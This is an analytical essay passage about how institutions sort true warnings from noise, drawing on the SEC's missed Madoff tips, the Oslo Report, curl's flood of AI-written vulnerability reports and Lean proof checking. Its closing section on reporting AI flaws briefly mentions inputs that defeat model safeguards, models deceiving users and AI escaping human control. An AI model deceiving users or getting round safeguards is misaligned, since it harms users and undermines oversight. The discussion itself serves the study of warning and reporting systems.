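The 1993 study does not answer this question, because the agency had judged all the rejected inventions in it to be technically sound and commercially valuable. Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much the program's support helped, and they compared the program's inventions with 179 that the agency had turned down only because they seemed to offer too little energy benefit. The researchers heard back from 79 of the rejected inventors. Among inventions with no sales by the year of application, 7 per cent of the rejected group later sold something, compared with 18 per cent of those in the program. One rejected invention, a reusable caulking yarn, brought in $905,000. Its sales do not show that the agency was wrong, since the agency had already judged that it could sell.

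The roughly 700 inventions that had failed the in-depth study by October 1989 would have been a better group in which to look for mistakes. The researchers suspected that these were about as good as the ones that passed. The agency was separating the top 2 per cent of inventions from the top 5 per cent, and they argued that reviewers in similar tasks, such as choosing among job applicants, disagree by more than that. Their evidence was two personal communications, so this is only a reasonable guess. They did not study this group because contacting the inventors would have led many to reopen their cases. Even that study would have missed the roughly 95 per cent of submissions that failed earlier, where a quick reader has the most chances to reject something good.

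### Whether to give reasons

At first, the Naval Consulting Board told inventors why it had rejected their ideas. Many wrote back to argue, and the board eventually stopped giving specific reasons. Scott thought it "almost impossible to convince any inventor" by letter that his invention was worthless. Inventors who visited the office and heard an examiner explain the problem were more likely to accept the decision than those who got a letter, and many of them laughed and walked out. People who come in person may be easier to persuade than people who write, but some inventors were so eager for a hearing that they traveled about 1,500 miles to the board's San Francisco office.

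According to the 1987 evaluation by Brown and colleagues, the energy program, by contrast, explained its rejections in detail and invited inventors to fix the problem and resubmit at the same stage. It had previously rejected about 15 per cent of the inventions it went on to recommend, which comes to almost 60 of the nearly 400 it had recommended by the end of 1986. Many may have improved between attempts, so the first rejections were not necessarily mistakes. But the program would probably have lost most of these inventions if it had not explained its rejections and allowed inventors to resubmit.

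An explanation could also help an inventor who never got support. One built a clock that showed how much an appliance cost to run, assuming that electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The reviewer objected to the fixed price, and the inventor changed the clock so that users could set the price themselves, but he still sold only about $1,000 worth.

Like the naval board, the program got arguments from inventors it rejected. More than 40 per cent of those who failed the in-depth study appealed, and many kept protesting for several years. If 40 per cent of 700 inventors appealed over about 14 years, the agency received some 20 appeals a year, which sounds manageable. There are no figures for appeals at the earlier stages, where the program rejected far more people.

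The kind of reason given for a rejection also seems to affect the burden of appeals. The 179 inventors in the comparison group received rejection letters that praised their work and referred them to other programs, and Brown and colleagues say these letters did not create the same burden. But they also report that one of these inventors, like many others in their survey, asked members of Congress to lobby the agency.

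An institution that receives warnings could combine the two approaches. A first reader could give a standard reason for rejection, such as too little technical detail. This takes seconds and tells the sender what to add. Experts could write full explanations only for the few warnings they had studied closely.

The way an institution treats its mail can also affect who writes to it. Hansard (1918) records a July exchange about whether officials at Britain's Ministry of Munitions could take out patents. An MP said that inventors were very reluctant to send the ministry their ideas, while a government spokesman saw no reason to believe that the ministry's procedure discouraged valuable submissions. A board cannot settle such a dispute with its own counts, because they leave out everyone who decided not to write.

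### Telling the public what is already known

The naval board concluded that most of its mail was poor because the public did not know what problems the Navy faced. It published a bulletin on submarines in July 1917. In 1918 it issued two more with a committee of engineering societies, on submarines and on improving aeroplanes. Scott reports that the bulletins reduced the number of worthless suggestions and slightly raised the average quality of the rest.

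He gives no figures, and the volume of mail also rose and fell with the news. The first bulletin came out three months after the surge of April 1917, and by then the mail might have been falling anyway. The effect is believable, since a person who learns that the Navy has already tried an idea has less reason to send it. But the energy program's staff ran workshops to explain the program, and the agency still turned away more than half of all requests at the first step. Guidance can probably remove some noise, but an institution that relies on it will still need people to read the mail.

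Secrecy limits how much an institution can explain. The naval inventors got most of their information from censored newspapers, and Scott thought they needed better information more than anything else. He also saw that anything the board sent them might reach the enemy. An agency that asks for warnings about weapons or security flaws has the same difficulty, because a full list of the dangers it knows about could help an attacker.

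### Keeping readers alert

Scott noticed that everyone who read the public's inventions, whether civilian or officer, soon became negative about them. He could not tell whether people dislike disruptive ideas or the poor quality of the mail had worn the readers down. The rarity of good submissions alone could have produced this attitude. If only one submission in 1,000 deserved a committee's time, an examiner who rejected everything unread would have been right 99.9 per cent of the time.

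Heavy workloads made the problem worse because busy examiners judged only what was on the page, rather than looking further into strange suggestions that might have been useful. Many examiners also had their own ideas about how the Navy should spend its money, and a stranger's proposal had to be remarkable to displace those ideas.

Scott proposed that one group of readers should grade the mail without deciding whether the Navy could use it. They would then pass the best letters to people who had not spent their days reading the worst ones and who still expected to find something useful. For suggestions from within the Navy, he wanted reviewers whose job was to find good ideas rather than get through a backlog. A clerk would copy each suggestion and replace the sender's name with a number, so the reviewers could not tell whether it came from a ship's commander or an ordinary sailor.

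## Judging a warning by its sender

Scott wanted reviewers to judge naval suggestions without knowing who had sent them. Most screeners instead look first at the sender's credentials, employer, track record and manner. Looking up a job title takes seconds, while checking a technical claim can take an expert days. These cues are also often right. Browning had no qualifications in seismology, and an official who ignored his earthquake forecast for that reason alone would have made the correct decision.

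### What the sender's identity can tell a screener

Physicists use such cues every day. Many post new papers on arXiv, a public website, before any journal has reviewed them. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes how the site keeps out unsuitable work. From 2004, a first-time author needed endorsements from two established authors, unless the site gave automatic approval on grounds such as academic affiliation. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, defined the community as "the people we know and respect and the people they refer to us". Collins and colleagues conclude that the site's criteria are essentially social, because they show whether a contributor is "one of us".

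Gravitational-wave scientists gave several reasons for ignoring a published paper that challenged the basis of their work. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The style also seemed wrong, and attacks on relativity had gone out of date. Only the last reason has much to do with what the paper argued.

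The agency in the earlier example receives 10,000 submissions, 10 of them genuine warnings. Suppose that 60 per cent of the genuine warnings and 5 per cent of the worthless submissions come from people with a recognised post in the relevant field. If the agency read only those, it would keep 6 genuine warnings among 506 submissions, a precision of 1.2 per cent, for almost no effort. But it would lose the four genuine warnings from people without such a post, and any other agency using the same rule would reject them too.

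About one in 2,400 of the rejected submissions would be genuine. If catching a true warning is worth $10 million, spending $20,000 to investigate each submission would waste money, but a check that could catch a true warning would still be worthwhile if it cost less than about $4,200 per submission. When a sender has weak credentials, it therefore makes sense to start with a cheap check rather than skip checking.

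### Harry Markopolos and the Madoff fraud

The best-documented failure of this filter concerns a fraud, not a technology. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had received warnings about him for 16 years. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the agency's inspector general, describes an investigation that searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Few dismissed warnings about technology have led to an inquiry on that scale, and Madoff's confession leaves no doubt that the warnings were true. The main difference from warnings about future technology is that other institutions held records that could have exposed Madoff, while such records often don't exist for a technology still to come.

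Harry Markopolos worked at a Boston investment firm, where his boss was pressing him for better results. ABA Journal's *How SEC Probe Missed Alleged $50B Madoff Fraud, Despite 2000 Tip* reports that he and a colleague tried to reproduce Madoff's returns on paper and failed, even with a mathematician's help. He later told Congress that it had taken him four hours to work out that Madoff's business was a fraud, according to The Washington Times (2009).

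Markopolos sent the SEC three versions of his complaint, which Kotz dates to May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. Markopolos's own timeline, published by Regulatory Compliance Watch, puts the second in October 2001, after an official in the Boston office asked him to resubmit. The 2005 version listed about 30 red flags, including impossibly steady returns and an unrealistically large claimed volume of options trading. Markopolos called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and offered front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders, as a less likely explanation.

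The SEC looked into Madoff's advisory business several times, but Kotz doesn't trace any of these inquiries to the first two versions. In an NPR interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2010), Markopolos blamed rivalry between the agency's Boston and New York offices, which he said "got along about as well as the Yankees and Red Sox". The table shows how close the staff came to the truth.

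| Inquiry | What prompted it | What happened to the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme | Staff got share-holding records from Madoff himself, not from the Depository Trust Company, which kept them |
| Examination begun in 2004 | A respected hedge fund manager's complaint | Staff drafted a request to the securities dealers' association for trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
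| Examination, 2005 | Another firm's internal emails doubting Madoff | A financial institution reported no activity in his account, and the official who received the answer did not follow it up |
| Investigation, 2005–06 | Markopolos's third submission | The dealers' association found no options positions on the date in question, and staff went no further |

Kotz's outside experts thought the most important step in such a case was to verify the trades independently, but the SEC never completed that step. Kotz believes a direct request to the Depository Trust Company in 1992 would very probably have exposed the fraud, 16 years before Madoff confessed.

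The 2005 complaint went to Simona Suh, a lawyer in the New York office who had never worked on a Ponzi case. She testified under oath to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that she had understood the allegation was very serious. But she was concerned that Markopolos was "not an insider to the scheme" and had no personal knowledge of it. She searched for him online and found little. Meaghan Cheung, a more senior colleague, wrote that she had "some qualms" about a self-described independent fraud analyst.

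The Boston office knew more about Markopolos. It reported that he had very good sources but could believe them too readily, and that some of his tips had led to very good cases while others had come to nothing. An agency sorting thousands of tips rarely hears from someone with several good cases behind him. Suh agreed this record made him more credible, but said the team "really didn't give much thought or time" to it. She asked Cheung whether they should contact the experts Markopolos had named, and the answer was no. Markopolos had offered to travel to New York. Cheung spoke to him by phone, but Suh did not think they had ever met.

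In *The SEC Madoff Investigation Report*, Varma suspects that regulators are much better prepared for whistleblowers and "smoking gun" proof than for other kinds of complaint. An insider might have given Suh a forged account statement, but Markopolos could give her only an argument and some suggestions about where to look.

Distrust of outsiders explains only part of the failure. The hedge fund manager had the standing that Markopolos lacked, and his complaint led to an examination. But Kotz found that the examiners in 2004 and 2005 were inexperienced, focused on front-running and accepted implausible answers from Madoff. The two teams worked in different offices, and one learned of the other only when Madoff mentioned it. When Markopolos's complaint arrived, an SEC official told Suh's colleagues that it raised "basically some of the same issues" as the earlier work, although the examiners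 had not looked for a Ponzi scheme.

These failed inquiries also did harm because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them. Several private firms had decided against investing with him because of the same red flags, though they had no legal power to demand his records.

### The SEC's tip system after Madoff

Kotz was preparing recommendations to address these mistakes. Staff would record where each tip came from, who decided whether to act on it, and why. Someone experienced in the subject would review a tip before anyone dropped it, and investigators would interview the source of any credible complaint in depth. If a tip alleged fraud, examiners would check a sample of trades with an outside body.

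In 2010 Congress added a reward for tips. If a tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the sender can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The tip can be based on the sender's "independent analysis" as well as on personal knowledge, so an outsider like Markopolos, who worked out a fraud from public figures, can qualify.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, an article from the law firm Carlton Fields, gives comparable figures for the previous two years.

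| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

Sorting by sender is useful here because two senders account for 44 per cent of a year's tips. The SEC could give all their tips to one reader who knows their habits and would notice if they sent something different. It can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five in 2025. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. The annual report does not include the number of tips that proved correct, so the size of the rewards is weak evidence of how well the staff sort tips.

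### The Cassandra coefficient

In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, tried to replace hunches about senders with a checklist. They named it after Cassandra, the princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could not persuade anyone. According to a review in The Washington Times (2017), the user considers 24 factors in four groups (the warning, the decision-makers, the predictor and the critics), then rates each group high, medium, low or absent.

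A professional investor tried this on the Madoff warning in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. The table groups the reviewer's verdicts on the 24 factors.

| Group | Examples of factors | Factors that supported the warning | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; the experts' consensus is mistaken | 1 of 6 | Low |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; the remedy offends their ideology | 3 of 7 | Moderate |
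| The predictor | Proven expertise; reliance on data; an off-putting personality | 5 of 7 | High |
| The critics | A personal or professional stake; "now is not the time" | 1 of 4 | Low |

The reviewer concluded that the checklist would have given Markopolos's warning about Madoff somewhat low priority. Yet Clarke and Eddy count Markopolos among their Cassandras, so the checklist should fit him unusually well. The reviewer expected them to dispute some of the ratings, but a checklist is of limited use to an agency if careful readers can score the same warning so differently.

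Most of the factors help explain why people reject warnings, but they are little help in judging whether the warnings are true. Officials also reject false warnings because the event has no precedent, nobody is in charge or the remedy is unwelcome. Clarke writes in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the common attributes should help distinguish people who are likely to be right from those spreading baseless fear. But he and Eddy worked mainly from warnings that had come true, so they could not tell whether a factor is more common among true warnings than among false ones. Nobody has measured the checklist's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

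One of the Cassandras in Clarke and Eddy's book predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer Bayesian Investor objects that thousands of equally competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and sees nothing special about this forecaster. If 2,000 analysts each warned about a different company and 1 per cent of the companies failed, 20 analysts would seem to have foreseen a failure. The reviewer thought Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubted that they had explained how they chose. Some of the warnings they count as correct are also debatable. They claim that arming Syrian rebels, as the American ambassador Robert Ford advised, would have stopped ISIS from taking over the opposition, but the Washington Times reviewer thought the situation was much more complicated.

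Bayesian Investor began applying the checklist to four more warnings and kept getting "maybe" as the answer. One of the four was the old spoof warning about dihydrogen monoxide, a chemical name for water.

MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports a shorter test that Clarke gave in a talk. A Cassandra must be a recognised expert, not "any old person off the street", who relies on data and invites other experts to prove her wrong. These criteria bear more on whether the warning is true, but recognition depends on whom the screener asks. The Boston office knew Markopolos as a source of good cases, while Suh found almost nothing about him online.

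The book also applied the method to artificial intelligence. Its Cassandra was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability, in an "intelligence explosion", and escape human control. Bayesian Investor thought the chapter presented his concerns fairly well but found two mistakes. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within 70 years, and most by 2040. The reviewer put the share at less than half and suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused an intelligence explosion with the arrival of human-level AI. The book also attributed to Yudkowsky a plan for "checks and balances" on AI, which the reviewer thought would be about as effective as mice trying to control humans. The first mistake affects the warning's score, because expert consensus is one of the 24 factors, but what experts believed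 in 2017 has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

### What separates fringe science from the mainstream

An official who asks for a recognised expert needs to know whose recognition counts. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, tried to help policymakers who cannot judge the science themselves decide this. They interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. Qualifications did not separate the fringe from the mainstream, since at least nine of the 23 presenters at one conference had doctorates in physics or a related subject. Appearance did not separate them either, because most fringe papers look like ordinary ones.

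They looked instead at how each community works. Mainstream scientists live with a tension between the authority of shared knowledge and the freedom of individuals to challenge it. Fringe activities show one or more of six other features:

- Oblique orientation: the work is aimed at the public and not at other scientists, as in astrology.
- Norm violation: people break the basic rules of honest research, as when tobacco and oil lobbies paid for studies meant to create doubt.
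- Revolutionary intent: the aim is to change how science itself works. Creationists do this by making special room for divine intervention, whereas Einstein transformed physics but kept its reliance on observation.
- Primary opposition: a group exists mainly to attack an accepted theory, such as relativity.
- Pathological individualism: members prize lone brilliance and reject the authority of collective judgement.
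- Being past its sell-by date: scientists once debated the idea but lost interest without refuting it completely. University research on parapsychology is the main example.

Collins and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the mainstream consensus. They say that officials trying to understand that consensus can ignore claims from creationism, and should take a group less seriously if its main purpose is to oppose the mainstream. This advice about groups leaves room for someone who works alone. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted the missing steps in a proof of the Poincaré conjecture without submitting them to a journal. He was already highly respected, and he used arXiv, which ensured that other mathematicians would examine them.

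Markopolos would do well on this test. He used the ordinary reasoning of his profession, took his case to the responsible agency and named experts it could consult. The test would have served the SEC better than asking whether he was an insider.

Judging a warning by its sender works less well in what Collins and colleagues call the "marshy ground" between mainstream and fringe. Physicists long regarded questions about the foundations of quantum theory as barely respectable, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. The historian David Kaiser has since argued that research into these questions proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. Collins and colleagues say that extending their analysis to such cases will be harder. Warnings about new technology often fall between mainstream and fringe too, because the technology is too recent for scientists to have reached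 a consensus. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins acknowledges that politics moves faster than scientific agreement. He suggests looking for expertise, which he says people can recognise long before the truth is settled.

### Crank checklists

Some physicists use a much quicker test. John Baez's *The Crackpot Index* (1998) gives points for signs that a supposedly revolutionary theory is worthless. Baez learned to spot these signs while moderating an internet physics newsgroup. Every author starts with −5 points. Each word in capital letters adds 5, while comparing oneself to Galileo and claiming that the scientific establishment is conspiring against the theory each add 40. Bernhardt, who helps run the discussion site Physics Forums, has a similar list that gives 20 points for a link to a paper on a personal website and 40 for words such as "secret" or "breakthrough".

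The lists are partly jokes, and Collins and colleagues suggest that the humour may relieve the stress of rejecting work that could conceivably be sound. Their fieldwork partly supports Baez's item on conspiracies. Some people on the fringe were surprisingly ready to blame the rejection of their ideas on a conspiracy, often one they attributed to Jews. But Collins and colleagues also found that much of the fringe follows the usual scientific norms, so a screener who relied on such signs would still let many worthless papers through.

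A person who has been right but ignored for years can also score badly. Baez gives 10 points to an author who begins by saying how long he has worked on the theory, 10 for stressing that he worked alone, and 20 for mentioning past ridicule. After the 5-point starting credit, that comes to 35 points before anyone has considered the theory. An outsider with a genuine warning might truthfully say all three things by his third attempt, and each dismissal may make him sound more like a crank.

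Clarke trusts people who challenge other experts to prove them wrong, but Baez adds 10 penalty points if the challenge comes with prize money. Baez's highest penalty, 50 points, is for people who claim to have a revolutionary theory but make no concrete, testable predictions. A screener can apply that item without knowing anything about the sender.

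## Demanding evidence that is cheap to check

Baez asks for testable predictions, which are one kind of evidence a stranger can verify. If worthless claims almost never pass a test, a claim that passes deserves belief almost regardless of who sent it.

Among the agency's 10,000 submissions, people with a recognised post sent 6 of the 10 genuine warnings and 5 per cent of the worthless ones. Suppose the agency adds a quick test that 90 per cent of genuine warnings pass. The table gives the chance that a submission that passes the test is genuine.

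| Worthless submissions that pass the test | Sender has a recognised post | Sender has no such post |
|---|---|---|
| No test used | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

Without a test, a warning from someone with an institutional position is about 28 times as likely to be genuine as one from an outsider, but the sender's position makes almost no difference once the strictest test is applied. One employee would need about a year to test all 10,000 submissions at ten minutes each.

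### What makes evidence checkable

Good evidence is specific enough that a tester knows what would count as failure. Browning's earthquake forecast met that standard, but nobody could check it before the predicted date. Officials who have to act sooner need evidence they can test right away.

The evidence should also be reproducible, so that another person who follows the same steps gets the same result. Markopolos applied this test to Madoff's returns and could not reproduce them.

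The evidence should be hard to fake. Anyone can now produce a polished document, but it is much harder to crash a stranger's computer without having found a real fault.

Finally, the test has to require little effort from the person who receives the claim. Someone also has to carry it out, which the SEC's staff failed to do when they never sent their request for Madoff's trading data.

### The Oslo Report

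In September 1939 the physicist R. V. Jones joined British air intelligence to find out what new weapons Germany had. That month a speech by Hitler caused alarm because a translation error had turned it into a threat to use a secret weapon. In his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones said that at times of alarm many people come forward with information they think valuable, much of it useless.

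Britain's naval attaché in Oslo then received an anonymous letter offering a report on German technical developments. To accept, the British only had to open a German-language news broadcast with the words "Hullo, hier ist London". They did so, and in early November a package arrived with several typed pages and a small electronic tube.

Many British readers thought the Germans had planted the report, arguing that no single man could have known about so many weapons. HistoryNet reports that only Jones and a few others took it seriously. The table compares some of the report's claims, as translated in *Who was the Oslo person?*, with what happened later.

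| Claim in November 1939 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Radar had picked up British bombers 120 km from the German coast | The British photographed a coastal radar station and heard its signals in February 1941 |
| Engineers were working on a second radar with a 50 cm wavelength | British raiders captured parts of one in February 1942 |
| Engineers were developing a radio method of measuring a bomber's distance from base | German bombers used it during the Blitz |
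| The army was developing large rockets | The V-2 rocket was ready for use in September 1944 |
| Factories were making probably 5,000 Junkers 88 bombers a month | Germany built only about 15,000 in the whole war |
| An aircraft carrier would be ready by April 1940 | Germany never finished it |

A physicist could check some of the report at a desk. To measure distance, a ground station sent the bomber a signal that varied f times a second, and the bomber sent it back. The report's sender wrote that the returning signal would be out of step by an angle of 4πfa/c, where a is the distance and c the speed of light. He correctly stated that at 150 cycles per second, this angle reaches a full turn at 1,000 kilometres. But correct physics showed only that he was competent, since German intelligence could have asked a physicist to write a deceptive report.

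True secrets were better evidence of honesty, especially secrets that a deceiver would not want to give away, such as the sender's explanation of how to jam the coastal radar. Suppose a reader at first thinks the report is four times as likely to be a plant as to be honest, and that a deceiver would be half as likely as an honest source to include any given secret. Each confirmed secret then doubles the odds of honesty, so five independent ones raise them from 1:4 to 8:1. Facts the British already knew would have been much weaker evidence, because a plant also needs some true details to be convincing.

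In July 1940, Jones thought the report was either a plant meant to exaggerate German progress or the work of a German who had turned against his country. He favoured the second explanation because the information was generally accurate and the sender had added the tube without being asked. As far as anyone knew, the sender had also not tried to exploit the affair.

Jones then relied on a part of the Oslo Report that nobody had yet confirmed. When he learned of a new German bombing aid called the "Y Apparatus", he guessed that it used the distance-measuring method described in the report. The British had several months' warning and jammed the system the first time the Germans relied on it to lead other bombers. Jones gave some of the credit to one or two lucky guesses.

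In the 1950s he met the sender, Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who had been director of the research laboratory at Siemens & Halske, a German electrical company. Mayer knew a great deal about electronics but had picked up some of his other information second-hand, which probably explains the bomber figure. A confirmed claim about radar was therefore a good reason to trust him on radio navigation, but not on aircraft production.

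### Vulnerability reports

Software developers check outsiders' claims this way every day. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, sends the developers an explanation and often a short program that triggers the flaw. The developers can run the program and see the flaw themselves, whoever sent it.

The curl project, which makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has published an unusually full record of the security reports it receives. Curl has many billions of installations, so a serious flaw could affect a large part of the internet. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by project leader Daniel Stenberg, describes what happens to a report. At the time, the project had a security team of seven. Reports arrived privately through HackerOne, a website for this purpose, and someone responded within an hour on average.

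The team then tried to reproduce the problem and asked the reporter questions. It dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. If a vulnerability was real, the team and the reporter rated its severity as low, medium, high or critical and worked out a first fix. The team later published the flaw with a number from CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a human acknowledges each report, and the team explains any rejection.

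In the wider software industry, people who find flaws often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the developer has fixed it. This gives developers a reason to respond to a report promptly. Someone who warns a government agency about a future danger rarely has comparable leverage.

### How machine-written reports overloaded curl

The curl project began paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). But about 20 per cent of that year's submissions were "AI slop" (worthless machine-written reports), and only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine.

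Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzes a false report. It named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included invented output from a debugging tool. Trying to reproduce the problem exposes a report like this, but that takes a maintainer's time, and the sender can generate another in seconds. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards and left HackerOne.

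When curl returned to the site in March, the fabricated reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk hoping for money. AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl's figures do not show how much each change contributed.

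Better reports increased the team's workload. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the rate in 2024. If 15 per cent were still genuine, the team was getting at least one real vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025. The team had to understand and repair a real flaw, whereas it could dismiss a fabricated report once the demonstration failed.

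The project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg called the "summer of bliss". The break didn't solve the problem, and *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) describes about 10 new reports a day during part of October, each taking hours or days to assess. At four hours each, they would occupy five people full-time.

Rejecting every report written with AI would no longer work as a filter. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and that they were typically accurate but far too long. Producing a working demonstration now takes "a prompt or two". It used to take a lot of effort, which probably discouraged some people from reporting trivial problems.

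From 26 October, the project therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them, and kept private handling for the serious ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, notes that more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity. Publishing minor flaws early gives attackers more time to use them, a drawback the project accepted. Stenberg was less worried that people would post a serious flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem. Other institutions could also rely on this tendency. A sender who says that a danger is minor is probably not exaggerating, and that warning can go into a slower queue.

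### A real fault may not be a serious one

In November the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service that the AI company Anthropic runs for open-source software. The curl team had asked to join the service. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on these claims.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
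| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The repair proposed in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports had found something that needed fixing, so the scanner was good at detecting faults, though bad at identifying which ones mattered. Many of the bugs were in situations that real users are unlikely to meet. The project had also become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, which lowered the number of confirmations.

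A demonstration can therefore show whether a claim is true but not how much it matters. Judging importance takes someone who knows how people use the software, and that person's time is scarce. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 for a finding that cost 9 cents to produce. Contrast sells security products and has an interest in the comparison, but even at three minutes each, the reviews would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

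The same gap appears on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in critical software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed externally | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
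| Marked as disclosed to developers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, but they had examined only 17 per cent of the total. The confirmation rate may be lower for the rest if the reviewers started with the most promising.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 fixes as a staggering failure. Between early September and early November, total findings grew by nearly 12,000 and total fixes by 15. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and VulnCheck, a security company, argues that duplicates increase as findings wait and other people discover the same flaws.

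The count of fixes is probably too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the public record covers only open-source software and so omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Even 442 is a small share of the 93,450 CVE entries for 2026 that VulnCheck had counted by 9 November. Still, the candidates far outnumber the recorded fixes, and attackers can exploit a flaw while it waits to be fixed.

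### Mathematics and research forums

Readers of Donald Knuth's computer science textbooks have sent him corrections for more than fifty years. Each should be easy to check because it concerns a particular passage in a printed book. But in *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. AI had made his readers so productive that reports were arriving faster than he could read them. In a random sample, he found that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones.

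Knuth sampled the reports with little effort and found that most were repeats. If most had been wrong, he might have asked for better evidence. An up-to-date list of reported errors should help more with repeats, because readers can check it before they write. The naval board similarly used bulletins to tell inventors what the Navy had already tried.

A machine-written theory of physics or consciousness is harder to deal with because it may contain nothing a moderator can test, so the moderator has to read a long, fluent argument to find out whether it has any substance. AI had also made review articles and position papers quick to write, and in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv said it would take them only after a journal or conference had accepted them. The rule saves moderators time by leaving the sorting to journal and conference reviewers, but it also shuts out anyone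 whose argument has not yet been accepted elsewhere.

Mathematicians have a much stronger filter. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. No expert is needed, and the result is the same whether the proof comes from a famous professor, an unknown amateur or an AI system. The author has to do the hard work of translating the proof into Lean, so rejecting even a large number of bad proofs takes readers little time.

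Checking a proof by hand can take years. Referees spent several years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. In 2014 Hales and his colleagues completed a version that two programs similar to Lean had checked.

A reader still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the author claims to have proved, and that the author has not added an unproved assumption. This is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof. But Lean cannot check whether a theorem is important, or whether its assumptions describe the real world. A proof that an AI system is safe under certain conditions is of little use if the system will not operate under those conditions.

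### Which AI warnings an outsider can demonstrate

Some warnings about AI resemble vulnerability reports, and in 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. To be easy to check, a report should include the exact version and settings of the model, the full input and output, and the rule or safety claim that the behaviour contradicts. Official portals for reports about AI could collect the same details.

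The number of attempts also matters, because an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it and could wrongly reject the report. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A report that includes only the most alarming answer from 10,000 inputs is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves, but even one answer may justify action if it is a usable recipe for a weapon.

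| Warning | Evidence an outsider could attach | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| An input defeats a safeguard | The input and the model's output | How much harm the output could do |
| A model has a dangerous capability | A record of the model completing a relevant task | Whether success at the task would carry over to real harm |
| A model deceived its user | The model's statements beside a log of its actions | Whether the instructions or the test caused the behaviour |
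| Future AI systems will escape human control | An argument, current trends and dated predictions | Whether today's evidence says much about those systems |

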